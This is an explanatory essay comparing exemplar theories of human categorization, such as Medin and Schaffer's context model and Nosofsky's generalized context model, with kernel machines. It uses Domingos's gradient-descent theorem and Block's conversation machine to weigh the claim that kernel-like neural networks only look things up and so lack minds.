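# Exemplar Theories of Human Categorization and the Claim That Kernel-Like Systems Only Look Things Up

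## Exemplars, kernels and the argument in dispute

Exemplar theory, from cognitive psychology, holds that people categorize a new thing by comparing it with remembered instances of several kinds and choosing the kind whose instances it most resembles. Psychologists have expressed this theory in equations that closely match those of kernel machines, a family of learning programs from computer science. The match bears on a dispute about artificial neural networks. Some mathematical results describe trained networks as kernel machines too, and one might conclude that such networks only look up stored data and do not think. But if people also categorize things by their similarity to stored instances, and people think, then that conclusion is wrong or at least needs more argument.

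### Rules, prototypes and exemplars

To categorize a thing is to treat it as a member of some kind. Suppose a woman in a park sees a small hairless animal she has never seen before. If she takes it for a dog, she will expect it to bark, to answer a whistle and possibly to bite. If she takes it for a cat, she will expect something else. She can't see any of this in the animal, so she infers it from the category, which she in turn infers from other animals she has come across. Psychologists therefore treat categorization as a problem of generalizing from learned cases to new ones. People can generalize too narrowly, for example by accepting only exact copies of the family pet as dogs, or too broadly, by accepting anything with four legs.

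According to a rule account, the woman applies a condition on features, such as "it has four legs and fur, and it barks", without thinking back to any particular dog. Rules are appealing because they work the same way on every animal, whichever ones she has met. But good rules are hard to write. The animal by the hedge has no fur, so by this rule it is not a dog, and many everyday kinds are difficult to define by any such list.

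A prototype is a summary of a category, usually the average of its members. On this account, she has summarized all the dogs she has seen as one average dog, furry and knee-high, and all the cats as one average cat, and she judges which of the two the newcomer is more like. Two summaries replace hundreds of animals, but they lose information. The newcomer is bald and about the size of a cat, so it may well be closer to the average cat.

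An exemplar is a remembered instance, such as the neighbour's Labrador, the terrier at the bakery, or the nearly hairless Chinese crested that her aunt used to own. In exemplar models, she compares the animal by the hedge with every remembered dog and every remembered cat, rather than with a summary of each category. She adds up the similarities for each category and favours the one with the larger total. Her aunt's dog is so similar to the animal that it can determine the result almost alone. This can happen without her consciously recalling the dog, since using a memory in a judgement may be quite different from calling it to mind. Most exemplar models also let her attend more to some features than to others, so the shape of the muzzle may count for a lot and size for little.

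Prototype and exemplar models differ in what they compare a new item with. Peters (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 10*, defines prototype models by the item's similarity to the prototypes of the candidate categories and exemplar models by its summed similarity to all their known members, and adds that the exemplar model can draw much more complex boundaries between categories. Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, called exemplar theory the most prominent cognitive theory of categorization for more than 30 years, but observed that nobody had given it a detailed neural interpretation in that time. Inferences from its equations to what happens in people's heads therefore call for caution.

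### Kernels and lookup tables

A kernel is a function that takes two items and returns one number, which people usually interpret as their similarity. The simplest is the linear kernel, which represents each item as a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. The Gaussian, or radial basis function, kernel is also common. It returns 1 for identical items and falls smoothly towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The word "similarity" suits the Gaussian kernel better, because under the linear kernel the item (1, 0) scores 3 with the item (3, 0) but only 1 with itself.

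A kernel machine is a learner built on such a function. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) describes the procedure as comparing an input with each training sample and weighting the samples by means of the kernel. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, writes the general form as

y = g( Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b )

The query x is the new animal, each xᵢ is a training example, and K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between them. The weight aᵢ determines how much example i counts and in which direction. When the examples come with known answers, aᵢ is typically a linear function of example i's answer. The constant b is the total before any comparisons are added, and g is an optional last step that converts the total into the required kind of output, such as a yes or no. Learning sets the weights and b. The designer may choose the kernel beforehand,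 or the machine may learn it too.

An example with invented numbers shows the parallel with exemplar theory. Suppose the kernel gives the newcomer 0.9 with the aunt's dog, 0.3 with the terrier, 0.1 with the Labrador, and 0.3 and 0.2 with two remembered cats. Every dog has the weight +1 and every cat −1, b is 0, and g outputs "dog" whenever the total is positive. The total is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the output is "dog". Without the aunt's dog, the total falls to −0.1 and the same machine outputs "cat". The generalized context model, one of the most prominent exemplar models, uses the same sort of sums but turns them into a probability for each answer.

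A lookup table, by contrast, lists inputs with their answers, and using it means finding the input and reading off its answer. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes this as retrieving an output instead of generating one. The paper's example is a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and has no answer for 13 × 12. The woman's lookup table would list the five animals she already knows. The newcomer is not on it, so the table would return nothing, whereas the kernel machine returned 0.8.

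Yetman describes a looser kind of store, a toy English–French translator that sorts words into buckets by the pairs of letters they contain. The word "kitty" is not among its stored words, but it shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the translator puts it in the bucket for "kitten" and outputs *chaton*. Some critics of language models call this approximate retrieval. Much of the disagreement is about whether a store that can answer unlisted inputs is still a lookup table.

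### The lookup inference

Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data". He also proved that networks trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network in small steps that reduce its error, are approximately kernel machines. Put the two together and a short argument leads to a large conclusion:

1. The system's output is a similarity-weighted sum over stored examples.
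2. A system whose output is such a sum does no more than retrieve what it has stored.
3. So the system does no more than retrieve what it has stored.
4. A system that does no more than retrieve what it has stored has no mind.
5. So the system has no mind.

The weak form of the inference stops at line 3, with a claim about what the system does. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) takes a position of this kind on large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, though his argument does not rely on kernels. He argues that language models reconstruct a continuation word by word, whereas a database retrieves its entries exactly, and he calls this reconstruction "universal approximate retrieval". He asks whether the models can do principled reasoning or only give correct answers from memory and pattern finding. If a system could not do principled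 reasoning, it would still take a further argument to show that it had no mind. In the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) asked in similar terms whether the models are more than approximate lookup tables, and concluded, with qualifications, that they are.

The strong form of the argument continues to line 5, so it depends heavily on line 4. Lookup tables make line 4 tempting. Yetman points out that a long enough table can reproduce any finite pattern of behaviour, including patterns that people produce by thinking. Good behaviour alone therefore does not show that there is thought behind it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave a famous example. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing, and a machine that stores the list. When somebody types a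 sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. Millière and Buckner, in the first part of their introduction, liken its procedure to a lookup in a hash table, a standard structure for finding stored entries. Block's general conclusion, which he called psychologism, was that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

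Block's verdict on his conversation machine does not automatically apply to kernel machines. The conversation machine finds exact matches and only receives inputs its programmers foresaw, whereas kernel machines are used to handle inputs nobody foresaw. Line 2 has to justify applying the verdict despite this difference. Block's machine is a clear case at one extreme, and he offered no worked-out test for systems in between. He held that it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, suggested that this might have something to do with abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and admitted that he wished he could say more.

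### The precedent

The reply from psychology is shorter:

1. Human categorization is kernel-like: people's answers follow a similarity-weighted sum over remembered instances.
2. Human categorization is cognition.
3. So being kernel-like does not rule out cognition.

Block anticipated this kind of argument. He imagined an objector asking whether he would still insist that people are not intelligent if they turned out to process information just as the conversation machine does. Block was not sure what he would say. One answer he considered was that if "intelligence" refers to whatever people do, he would have to admit that the machine is intelligent. On that view, his position depends on the empirical claim that people do not work like the machine. He thought the claim was safe, and it surely is for a machine that searches a list of ready-made conversations. Exemplar theory replaces the objector's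 supposition with a much less absurd one that psychologists have taken seriously for decades.

Lines 2 and 4 of the lookup inference together imply that nothing kernel-like has a mind. The precedent is a counterexample, so at least one of the two lines must be false, but it doesn't settle which. One can keep line 2, grant that the woman in the park only retrieves, and reject line 4, since retrieving would then be one of the things minds do. Or one can keep line 4 and reject line 2, because comparing an unfamiliar animal with every dog one has known is already more than retrieval. Only rejecting line 2 answers the weak form, since a defender of that form can accept the whole precedent and say that people also look things up when they categorize.

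The two arguments are also mismatched in scale, because the lookup inference is about a whole system and the precedent is about one capacity. The woman has a mind, but she is much more than a categorizer, and a critic may say that her categorizing counts as cognition only because of everything that surrounds it.

Even if both premises hold, the human precedent refutes at most the universal claim that no kernel-like process is cognition. It doesn't settle whether any particular network has cognition. A spreadsheet could calculate the 0.8 in the example above, and nobody would say it thinks. The precedent may weaken more cautious claims, but it doesn't refute them. Yetman, for example, who writes about table lookup rather than kernels, says only that language models would be less plausible candidates for having cognition if they worked by memorization and lookup.

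This leaves room for three positions. The first is that a kernel-like system only looks things up, whatever may be true of people. The second is that retrieving similar instances is itself cognition, as the human case shows. The third is that the precedent proves little, because two things can share an equation and little else. People who hold these positions disagree about whether weighting by similarity is already more than lookup, and whether people really categorize by similarity to remembered instances. They also disagree about whether a formula that sums over examples means that the system stores those examples and looks them up, or only that its learned weights give the same answers. Finally, they disagree about whether trained networks generalize to new cases the way exemplar models do.

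## The case that a kernel-like system only looks things up

A defender of the lookup inference can draw on both Block's argument about the conversation machine and Domingos's theorem about trained networks, which were developed separately. Neither author concluded that neural networks have no minds, but together their arguments make that conclusion look reasonable.

### Block's conversation machine

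Block argued against a behaviourist definition of intelligence. In 1950 Alan Turing had suggested replacing the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Behaviourists, who explain mental terms by what a thing does or would do, could turn this test into an account of what intelligence is. Block first improved that account. He removed the human judge, because a crude program can fool one. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist had about two hundred lines of code, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block also allowed for people who could answer sensibly but can't move or don't want to reply. In the improved account, intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

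Block's conversation machine has this capacity. Its programmers choose a personality to imitate, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and work out what she might say to anything anyone could type. In one version, they arrange the conversations as a tree. The visitor's first sentence selects a branch, the programmers' reply comes next, the visitor's second sentence selects a smaller branch, and so on until the hour is up. The machine only follows branches. Block said the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This was his answer to the objection that a plain list could need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe.

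If the machine makes a clever pun, the credit goes to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

Block considers the machine unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort", rather than because its lines are second-hand. In a footnote he says that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no clever programmers behind it. He rules out some kinds of processing without saying which kind intelligence needs, and he grants that Martians could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us. So a defender of the lookup inference has to show only that what networks do is too elementary, not that they work differently from people.

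*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a formula for what happens inside a network, such as the one Domingos offers, is little evidence of whether the network is intelligent. The defender would need evidence from the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, and Domingos also gives some examples of those.

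### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

The proof is short and mostly adds up the same terms in a different order. A network gives each input x a score f(x), such as a rating of how dog-like an animal is. The score depends on the network's weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each training example xᵢ has a right answer yᵢ and a penalty that grows as the network's score moves away from yᵢ. The loss L is the sum of these penalties.

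Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Domingos lets the steps become infinitely small, so that the weights move smoothly over the training time t. Mathematicians call this gradient flow:

dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ

Now take an animal that is not among the training examples, such as the hairless one in the park. Its score also changes during training, because the weights do. By the chain rule of calculus, the speed of this change is the sensitivity of the score to each weight, multiplied by the speed of that weight, added up over all the weights:

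df(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · dwⱼ/dt

The training examples enter through the speeds of the weights. Since the loss has one term for each example, so does the speed of every weight:

dwⱼ/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

Here eᵢ is the rate at which the penalty for example i rises as its score rises. For the usual squared-error penalty (half the square of the difference), eᵢ is simply the score minus the right answer, or how wrong the network currently is about that example. Putting the third equation into the second and collecting the terms for each example gives

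df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ · Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂wⱼ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

Kₜ, the tangent kernel, is the linear kernel applied to lists of sensitivities instead of lists of features. Its value for two animals is high if changing the weights tends to push both their scores the same way, so correcting a mistake about one also moves the score of the other.

The last step is to add up these changes over the whole of training. The path kernel K(x, xᵢ) is the total of the tangent kernel from start to finish, and the trained network's score is

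f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The term b is the score the network gave x before training. Each aᵢ is the average of −eᵢ over training, with more weight on moments when the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ was large.

The two ways of doing the sum give the same result in a very small model. The score is w₁ times muzzle length plus w₂ times whisker length, and both weights start at 0. There are two training animals, with invented measurements: a Labrador (3, 1), whose right answer is +1, and a cat (1, 2), whose right answer is −1. Both score 0, so the errors are −1 and +1. One training step of size 0.1 adds a tenth of the Labrador to the weights and subtracts a tenth of the cat, which makes them (0.2, −0.1). A new animal (2, 1) then scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The same score can be calculated from the examples. The linear kernel between the new animal and the Labrador is 7, and between the new animal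 and the cat it is 4. A tenth of the difference is again 0.3. In this model the sensitivities are just the measurements, so the kernel never changes. In a deep network they change as the weights change, so the kernel depends on the whole path of training.

Domingos acknowledges that, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine, the aᵢ and b depend on the query x. The weight given to the Labrador can therefore change with each new animal instead of staying fixed. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* calls this dependence hard to interpret and suggests stopping before taking the averages. At each moment of training, the change in the network's output is exactly a kernel machine, with the current errors as its weights.

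In practice, training takes finite steps on small random batches of examples, so the original theorem described an idealization. Later work has extended it. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* covered finite steps but not Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) covers Adam and three other common methods, but only for the output averaged over the random choice of batches. In *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (June 2026), Morel, one of the mathematicians behind the earlier paper, presented further corrections for step size and random batches and said that they preserve the formula's structure. Much of this work comes from Morel and his collaborators, so it is better evidence that the mathematics is sound than that the whole field has adopted Domingos's reading.

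### What Domingos concludes

In *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, the slides for a talk, Domingos describes deep networks as "just kernel machines with a particular kernel". In *Uncovering secrets of the “black box”* (2020), an interview published by the Allen School, his department at the University of Washington, he said more bluntly that "all gradient descent does is memorize the training examples", and that the network then compares new examples with them. He called this a very old and simple kind of learning, and said it was a bit of a shock to find that deep learning was nothing more.

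Domingos says that a trained network stores its training examples as a superposition in its weights, meaning that it has added them together rather than kept each one separately. His analogy is that 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9 equals 3 × 21, so someone who has stored only the 21 can still get the right total. In the model above, the weights (0.2, −0.1) are the Labrador minus the cat, divided by ten. A deep network adds up the examples' lists of sensitivities rather than the examples themselves. On this account, the network is a fast, compressed kernel machine. A million images of a million pixels each would take up terabytes, and a conventional kernel machine would have to compare a new image with every one of them, whereas the network needs only its weights and a single pass.

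Domingos also thinks the theorem casts doubt on the usual explanation of why deep learning works, which is that networks discover new representations of their data, such as features of an animal's face that nobody programmed in. The features in his formula are the sensitivities of a function whose general form the designer chose in advance, and gradient descent only selects among them. He told the Allen School that there was "not much representation learning going on" in these networks. He didn't think all kernels were equally good, though. Convolutional networks, for instance, are built on the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture, and he counted this as real knowledge that improves their comparisons. He also said that deep networks can bring distant examples together, which makes complex functions easier to learn. So even on his view, the way a network compares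 new inputs with its training examples may be quite sophisticated.

He supports his reading with two observations about how networks behave. One is that they often seem to memorize and replay whole training instances, even when they generalize well, as we would expect of a system that builds its outputs from stored examples. The theory doesn't require this replaying to be common. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that language models do reproduce some passages word for word, but that this is "vanishingly rare relative to their overall behavior".

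The other observation is that networks are brittle, meaning their performance can drop sharply as an input moves away from the nearest training example. Statisticians expect the same of kernel methods when the inputs have many dimensions. In the interview he gives the example of a network that starts labelling a car as an ostrich after a minor change to the picture. The example is slightly awkward because people still see the altered picture as very similar to pictures of cars. It supports his explanation only if the change is large as measured by the path kernel.

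An experiment in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* is a better test. The network had to fill in the outline of a shape. Every case can be solved by going along each row of pixels and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing of the outline. After training on 10,000 shapes, the network's fillings overlapped the correct ones by 99.80 per cent, and it handled some tricky new shapes. But on a much more convoluted outline, the overlap fell to 51 per cent. A network that had learned the rule would have filled in that outline too. The paper takes this as support for Domingos's view that networks are "little more than a sophisticated kernel machine" interpolating between known data.

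The same paper also describes a network that learned the right procedure from examples. The researchers designed it around a one-row version of the rule and trained it on rows with 10 marks, and it made almost no errors on rows with 20. The success was fragile, since slightly widening one of the network's filters stopped it from finding the rule, and the researchers had built much of the solution into its design.

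Morel's later tests gave mixed results too. A network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 separated those digits well in the space of sensitivities, but the digits 5 to 9, which it wasn't trained on, didn't form separate clusters. Its kernel was therefore not useful for comparing kinds of digit missing from the training data. When the test used printed digits instead of handwritten ones, 77 out of 100 were still classified correctly.

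All of this concerns learning and representation. Domingos makes no claim in his paper about minds, thought or understanding, and he told the Allen School that he hadn't set out to criticize deep learning. He came closest when, describing what critics might make of his result, he said that methods so similar to 50-year-old algorithms are "hardly a recipe for solving AI!"

### From memorizing to having no mind

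A limited search found no published work that argues all the way from the kernel formula to the absence of a mind, though several recent works contain parts of the argument.

Morel comes close to the weak form, which says only that the system retrieves what it has stored. He describes "training as memory" and says that a network makes predictions by "retrieving these residuals". The residuals are the errors the network made on its training examples as it learned. They are odd things to look up, because they are corrections to earlier answers and no single one answers a new question.

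*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), which is closer to the subject of minds, proposes discussing reasoning in language models in terms of "invariances in the learned kernel as opposed to logical and systematic *thinking*". This kernel gives the probabilities of what comes next in a text. It doesn't compare the text with stored examples, so it differs from the kernel in exemplar theories, even though the proposal sounds much like the lookup inference.

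Others infer from how a system works that it lacks understanding, without mentioning kernels. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish-language discussion of whether language models understand, says that many experts deny it, mainly on the grounds that the models choose words by statistics and repeat patterns from their training data. It cites a thought experiment by the linguist Emily Bender, in which someone who knows no Thai is shut in a library of Thai books. With unlimited time, this person might learn to produce suitable replies from the patterns on the page, but would still not understand the language.

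According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the debate over whether a model generalizes or merely memorizes is often best read as "a proxy battle" over whether such systems can genuinely understand anything. The cruder claim that large language models "just memorize the training data" is common enough to be listed in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

The full inference therefore has to combine Domingos's claim about memorizing with Block's claim that sufficiently elementary processing rules out intelligence. Near the end of his paper, Block considers whether all unintelligent machines that could pass a conversation test might share "very simple processes operating over enormous memories". He doubts that they do, because a computer could also imitate a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body, and he thinks that such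 a computer wouldn't be intelligent either. Still, the phrase describes his conversation machine well, and a defender of the inference can connect the two claims by saying that it describes a kernel machine too.

A defender of the claim would argue that everything a kernel machine has learned about dogs comes from its examples. For every new animal, it compares, multiplies and adds. If it answers "dog", that is because people labelled similar animals "dog", much as one of Block's programmers thought of the pun. More examples may improve its answers, but the procedure stays as simple as before, just as a longer tape would let Block's machine talk for longer without making it any cleverer. The kernel machine also tends to fail when it has stored nothing similar, as one would expect of a memory. Block's machine never fails this way, since its programmers have foreseen everything. So the defender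 has some evidence from behaviour as well as from the formula, which is useful if Block was wrong to think that the processing decides the matter.

### A table of answers and a sum over examples

The step from Block's table of listed answers to a kernel machine most needs defending, because a kernel machine can score an animal that nobody listed. A defender can reply, on a fair reading of Block's footnote, that he objects to the elementary processing rather than the listing.

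But the argument then requires a kernel machine's processing to be elementary in the same way. Multiplying and adding are certainly simple, but the comparison may not be. Computing the path kernel between two pictures requires knowing how sensitive the network's output for each picture was to every weight at every moment of training. If the network does any sophisticated processing, the kernel value may already include some of it.

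Block also made an exception that helps the other side. He denied that the intelligence of any machine really belongs to its programmers. If we ever build an intelligent machine, he wrote, we will presumably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence will then be its own. Gradient descent looks like such a mechanism. On Domingos's reading it would not qualify, because a procedure that only stores examples is hardly what Block had in mind. But "memorize" is Domingos's word for what the network does, and the theorem shows only that the output equals a certain sum over the examples. That is equally true of the network that trained on rows with 10 marks and then filled in rows with 20.

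## The case that retrieving similar instances is cognition

Someone who cites exemplar theory as a precedent can accept most of this description of kernel machines, because exemplar theorists say much the same about people. They treat comparison with remembered instances as part of thinking, and have supported this view with equations and experiments since the 1970s.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed the context model, the predecessor of the generalized context model. At the time, two strong results supported prototype theory. In a typical experiment, people learned to sort distorted versions of a few patterns, such as arrangements of dots. They then classified the undistorted originals, which they had never seen, about as well as the versions they had studied. Days later, they had forgotten more about the studied versions than about the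 originals. They seemed to have formed a summary of each category that outlasted their memories of the examples. Medin and Schaffer thought those memories alone could produce both results.

### The product rule

In the context model, two items score 1 on a feature if they match and between 0 and 1 if they differ, depending on how alike the two values are. Yellow and orange might score 0.6, and yellow and blue 0.2. The similarity of the two items is the product of their scores on all the features. If every mismatch scores 0.3, items with one mismatch have a similarity of 0.3, items with two have 0.09, and items with three have 0.027.

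Because the scores multiply, one important difference can outweigh any number of resemblances. A mannequin looks like a person in many ways, but people don't classify it as one. If the mismatch on being alive scores nearly 0, the product is nearly 0 too, however closely the face and clothes match. A model that adds the scores has more trouble ruling out the mannequin, because the many matches can make up for that mismatch.

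Multiplication also makes one close match count for more than two moderate ones. If an animal differs from one remembered dog in one feature and from another in three, its similarities to them add up to 0.327. If it differs from each dog in two features, they add up to only 0.18, although the total number of mismatches is the same.

The model takes its name from the idea that each feature is part of the context for the others. People store a thing together with its surroundings, and a change in either makes the memory harder to retrieve. Medin and Schaffer remark that a strange-looking four-legged animal is more likely to be taken for a dog if it is on a leash in the street than if it is running through the woods.

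The model calculates the probability of choosing a category by dividing the total similarity to that category's instances by the total similarity to all remembered instances. In the earlier example with the hairless animal, the total similarity was 1.3 for the dogs and 0.5 for the cats, so the woman would say "dog" with a probability of 1.3/1.8, or about 0.72.

The woman need not do any arithmetic in her head. Medin and Schaffer assumed that a new item works as a cue that retrieves similar memories, and they considered the possibility that people judge by the first memory they retrieve. If each memory's chance of coming first is proportional to its similarity to the new item, she will say "dog" exactly as often as the formula predicts. The sum would then describe only the odds of her answers.

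### Nine cards in two categories

The best-known test of the model uses nine cards. Each card has four features, each with two possible values, written as 1 or 0. In one experiment the features were the colour, shape, size and number of the figures on the card. Category A contains 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contains 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. Psychologists call this the 5-4 structure, after the sizes of the categories. No single feature determines a card's category, but 1s are more common in A and 0s in B. The prototype of A is therefore 1111 and that of B is 0000, although B's members are evenly split on the second feature.

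Cards 1110 and 1010 differ only in the second feature, where 1110 has the value more typical of A. Card 1110 is one step from A's prototype, while 1010 is two steps from both A's and B's. A prototype account that weights the features equally therefore favors neither category for 1010. Other weights can bring 1010 closer to A's prototype than to B's, but none can make it closer to A's prototype than 1110 is.

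The context model makes the opposite prediction over a wide range of similarity values. With every mismatch worth 0.3, the similarities are as follows.

| Remembered card | Category | Similarity to 1010 | Similarity to 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1010 | A | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1011 | A | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1101 | A | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| 0111 | A | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| 1100 | B | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0110 | B | 0.09 | 0.3 |
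| 0001 | B | 0.027 | 0.0081 |
| 0000 | B | 0.09 | 0.027 |

For 1010, the A cards add up to 1.654 and the B cards to 0.297, so the probability of answering A is 1.654/1.951, or about 0.85. For 1110, the totals are 1.570 and 0.635, so the probability is only about 0.71. Two cards differ from 1010 in one feature, and both are in A. Three cards are that close to 1110, and two of them are in B.

The same sums account for the results that seemed to require a prototype. The prototype of category A, 1111, is not among the nine cards, but it is one step from four A cards and at least two steps from every B card. The model gives it a 0.86 probability of being an A, slightly higher than that of 1010, which the model has stored. The model has no summary of category A, and the prototype does well because it is near so many of the stored A cards.

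Medin and Schaffer represent forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness, so that mismatches reduce similarity less over time. If a mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.1 just after learning and by 0.4 a week later, the probability of answering A falls from 0.97 to 0.78 for the studied card 1010, but only from 0.95 to 0.81 for the unstudied card 1111. The unstudied card is then more likely than the studied one to be called an A, much as in the experiments with dot patterns.

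Medin and Schaffer gave the nine cards to 32 volunteers, who guessed the category of each card and then learned whether they were right. They repeated this until they made no mistakes or had seen the whole set 16 times. On average they made 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, as the context model predicted. The volunteers then sorted all 16 possible cards without feedback. They put 1010 in the right category 88 per cent of the time and 1110 only 78 per cent, but the difference was not statistically reliable on a measure that also included confidence. They called the unstudied 1111 an A 94 per cent of the time, and none of them recognized it as new.

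In another experiment, 32 different volunteers learned the same structure from simple drawn faces that varied in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height. They found this harder, and only 14 got through the set without a mistake. Errors averaged 5.5 for 1110 and 4.2 for 1010. The difference was reliable among those 14 but not in the whole group. When the researchers later asked for quick answers, all 14 were faster on 1010.

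The context model's advantage over its rivals was smaller in the overall pattern of results. In the card experiment, its ranking of the nine cards by difficulty correlated 0.99 with the observed ranking, against 0.81 for a general model that adds up features separately and includes prototype models as a special case. For the final sorting, the figures were 0.81 and 0.79. Medin and Schaffer acknowledged that the differences in accuracy were generally small and claimed that the context model at least deserved to be taken seriously. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda later argued that psychologists had read too much into results from the 5-4 structure.

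In the last stage of an experiment with a different set of six cards, the researchers laid the training cards on the table in two groups and asked participants where some new cards belonged. Even with nothing to remember, participants still favoured a category more when a new card had two close neighbours there than when it had one close neighbour in each group. This suggests that people compare whatever instances are available, and that memory is only one way of supplying them.

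### Distance, attention and sensitivity

Many things in the world don't come with two-valued features. Nosofsky's generalized context model, or GCM, treats each exemplar as a point in a space whose dimensions might be size, brightness or the angle of a line. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, set out its steps, which begin with the distance between a new item x and an exemplar a:

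d(x, a) = ( Σₘ wₘ |xₘ − aₘ|ʳ )^(1/r)

Here xₘ and aₘ are the positions of the two items on dimension m, and wₘ is the attention weight of that dimension. If r is 1, the model adds up the weighted differences (city-block distance), which suits dimensions that people easily tell apart, such as size and colour. If r is 2, it uses straight-line distance, which suits dimensions that people tend to see as a blend, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour.

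The model then turns distance into similarity:

s(x, a) = exp(−c · d(x, a))

The sensitivity c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The final step is the choice rule of the context model, with sums over the exemplars a in category A and b in category B:

P(A | x) = Σₐ s(x, a) / ( Σₐ s(x, a) + Σ_b s(x, b) )

The product rule follows from these equations when r is 1. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each dimension contributes its own factor, as each feature did before. A mismatch on a feature with values 0 and 1 contributes a factor of exp(−c · wₘ). With c at 4.8 and four equal weights of 0.25, that factor is about 0.3, the value in the table.

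Attention can change these similarities without changing anything in memory. In the 5-4 structure, the first and third features are the most informative. For each, four of the five A cards have a 1, but only one of the four B cards does. If someone notices this and shifts their attention weights to 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability of answering A rises from 0.71 to 0.87 for 1110 and from 0.85 to 0.92 for 1010. It falls from 0.74 to 0.62 for 1101, because that card's third feature is 0, as in most B cards.

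Sensitivity, c, determines how many exemplars affect a classification. If c is 0, every card is equally similar to every exemplar, and any card has a 5/9 chance of being called an A. With equal weights, doubling c from 4.8 to 9.6 means that each mismatch multiplies similarity by only 0.09, and the probability of being called an A rises to 0.98 for 1010 and 0.86 for 1110. If c is very high, each studied card practically retrieves only itself. The model then treats the nine studied cards much as a lookup table would, though it still classifies an unstudied card by its nearest neighbours.

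Attention weights also helped solve a puzzle about how categorizing things relates to telling them apart. If people often confuse two things, they presumably find them similar, so their confusions should predict how they categorize. Medin and Schaffer mention earlier work by Shepard and Chang suggesting that this holds only if people don't attend selectively to some dimensions. Nosofsky studied the problem in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship* (1986). His stimuli were 16 semicircles, in four sizes, each with a radial line at one of four angles. Participants learned to identify each semicircle individually and to sort the whole set into two categories in several ways.

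Nosofsky used each participant's identification mistakes to work out how far apart the semicircles were for that person. He then predicted categorization from the same distances, but let the attention weights change with the task. Someone sorting by size, for example, could stretch the space along the size dimension and shrink it along the other. With the weights free to change, the GCM fitted the categorization data closely, and there was some evidence that participants spread their attention nearly optimally for each task. The study had only two participants, so it is better evidence that the model can describe a person in detail than that it describes everyone.

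The plain context model also clearly failed in one case. Nosofsky and colleagues discuss experiments in which category A came up in 25 of 100 trials and category B in the other 75. One feature appeared in 60 per cent of A items and 20 per cent of B items, which makes 15 items of each kind, so an item with that feature was equally likely to belong to either category. But participants judged A to be considerably more likely, as if they had partly ignored how common B was. The context model can't produce this mistake. If it counts only exemplars that share the feature, it gives A a probability of 0.5, and if it also counts others, the probability moves towards 0.25.

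To fix this, Nosofsky and colleagues tested Kruschke's network, which stores exemplars and also learns how strongly to connect each one with each category. It adjusts the connections in proportion to its current error, instead of only adding another memory every time. In their two experiments, only this combination reproduced all the main patterns in people's answers. A network that learned about single features without storing exemplars did not, and neither did an exemplar model that didn't learn from errors. The improved model is also closer to a kernel machine, which learns a weight for each example.

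### One store for several judgements

If people keep individual instances in memory, they should be able to use them for more than categorizing, such as for recognition, or judging whether they have seen something before. In the last of Medin and Schaffer's experiments, people correctly called an unstudied card new 38 per cent of the time if two studied cards were very similar to it, but only 24 per cent if four were.

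Some psychologists thought that classification and recognition must draw on different memories, because performance on one does not always match performance on the other. Nosofsky replied in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988) that people might use the same memories differently for each task. To classify an item, they would compare its similarity to one category with its similarity to the others. To recognize it, they would judge its familiarity, which is its total similarity to everything they have stored.

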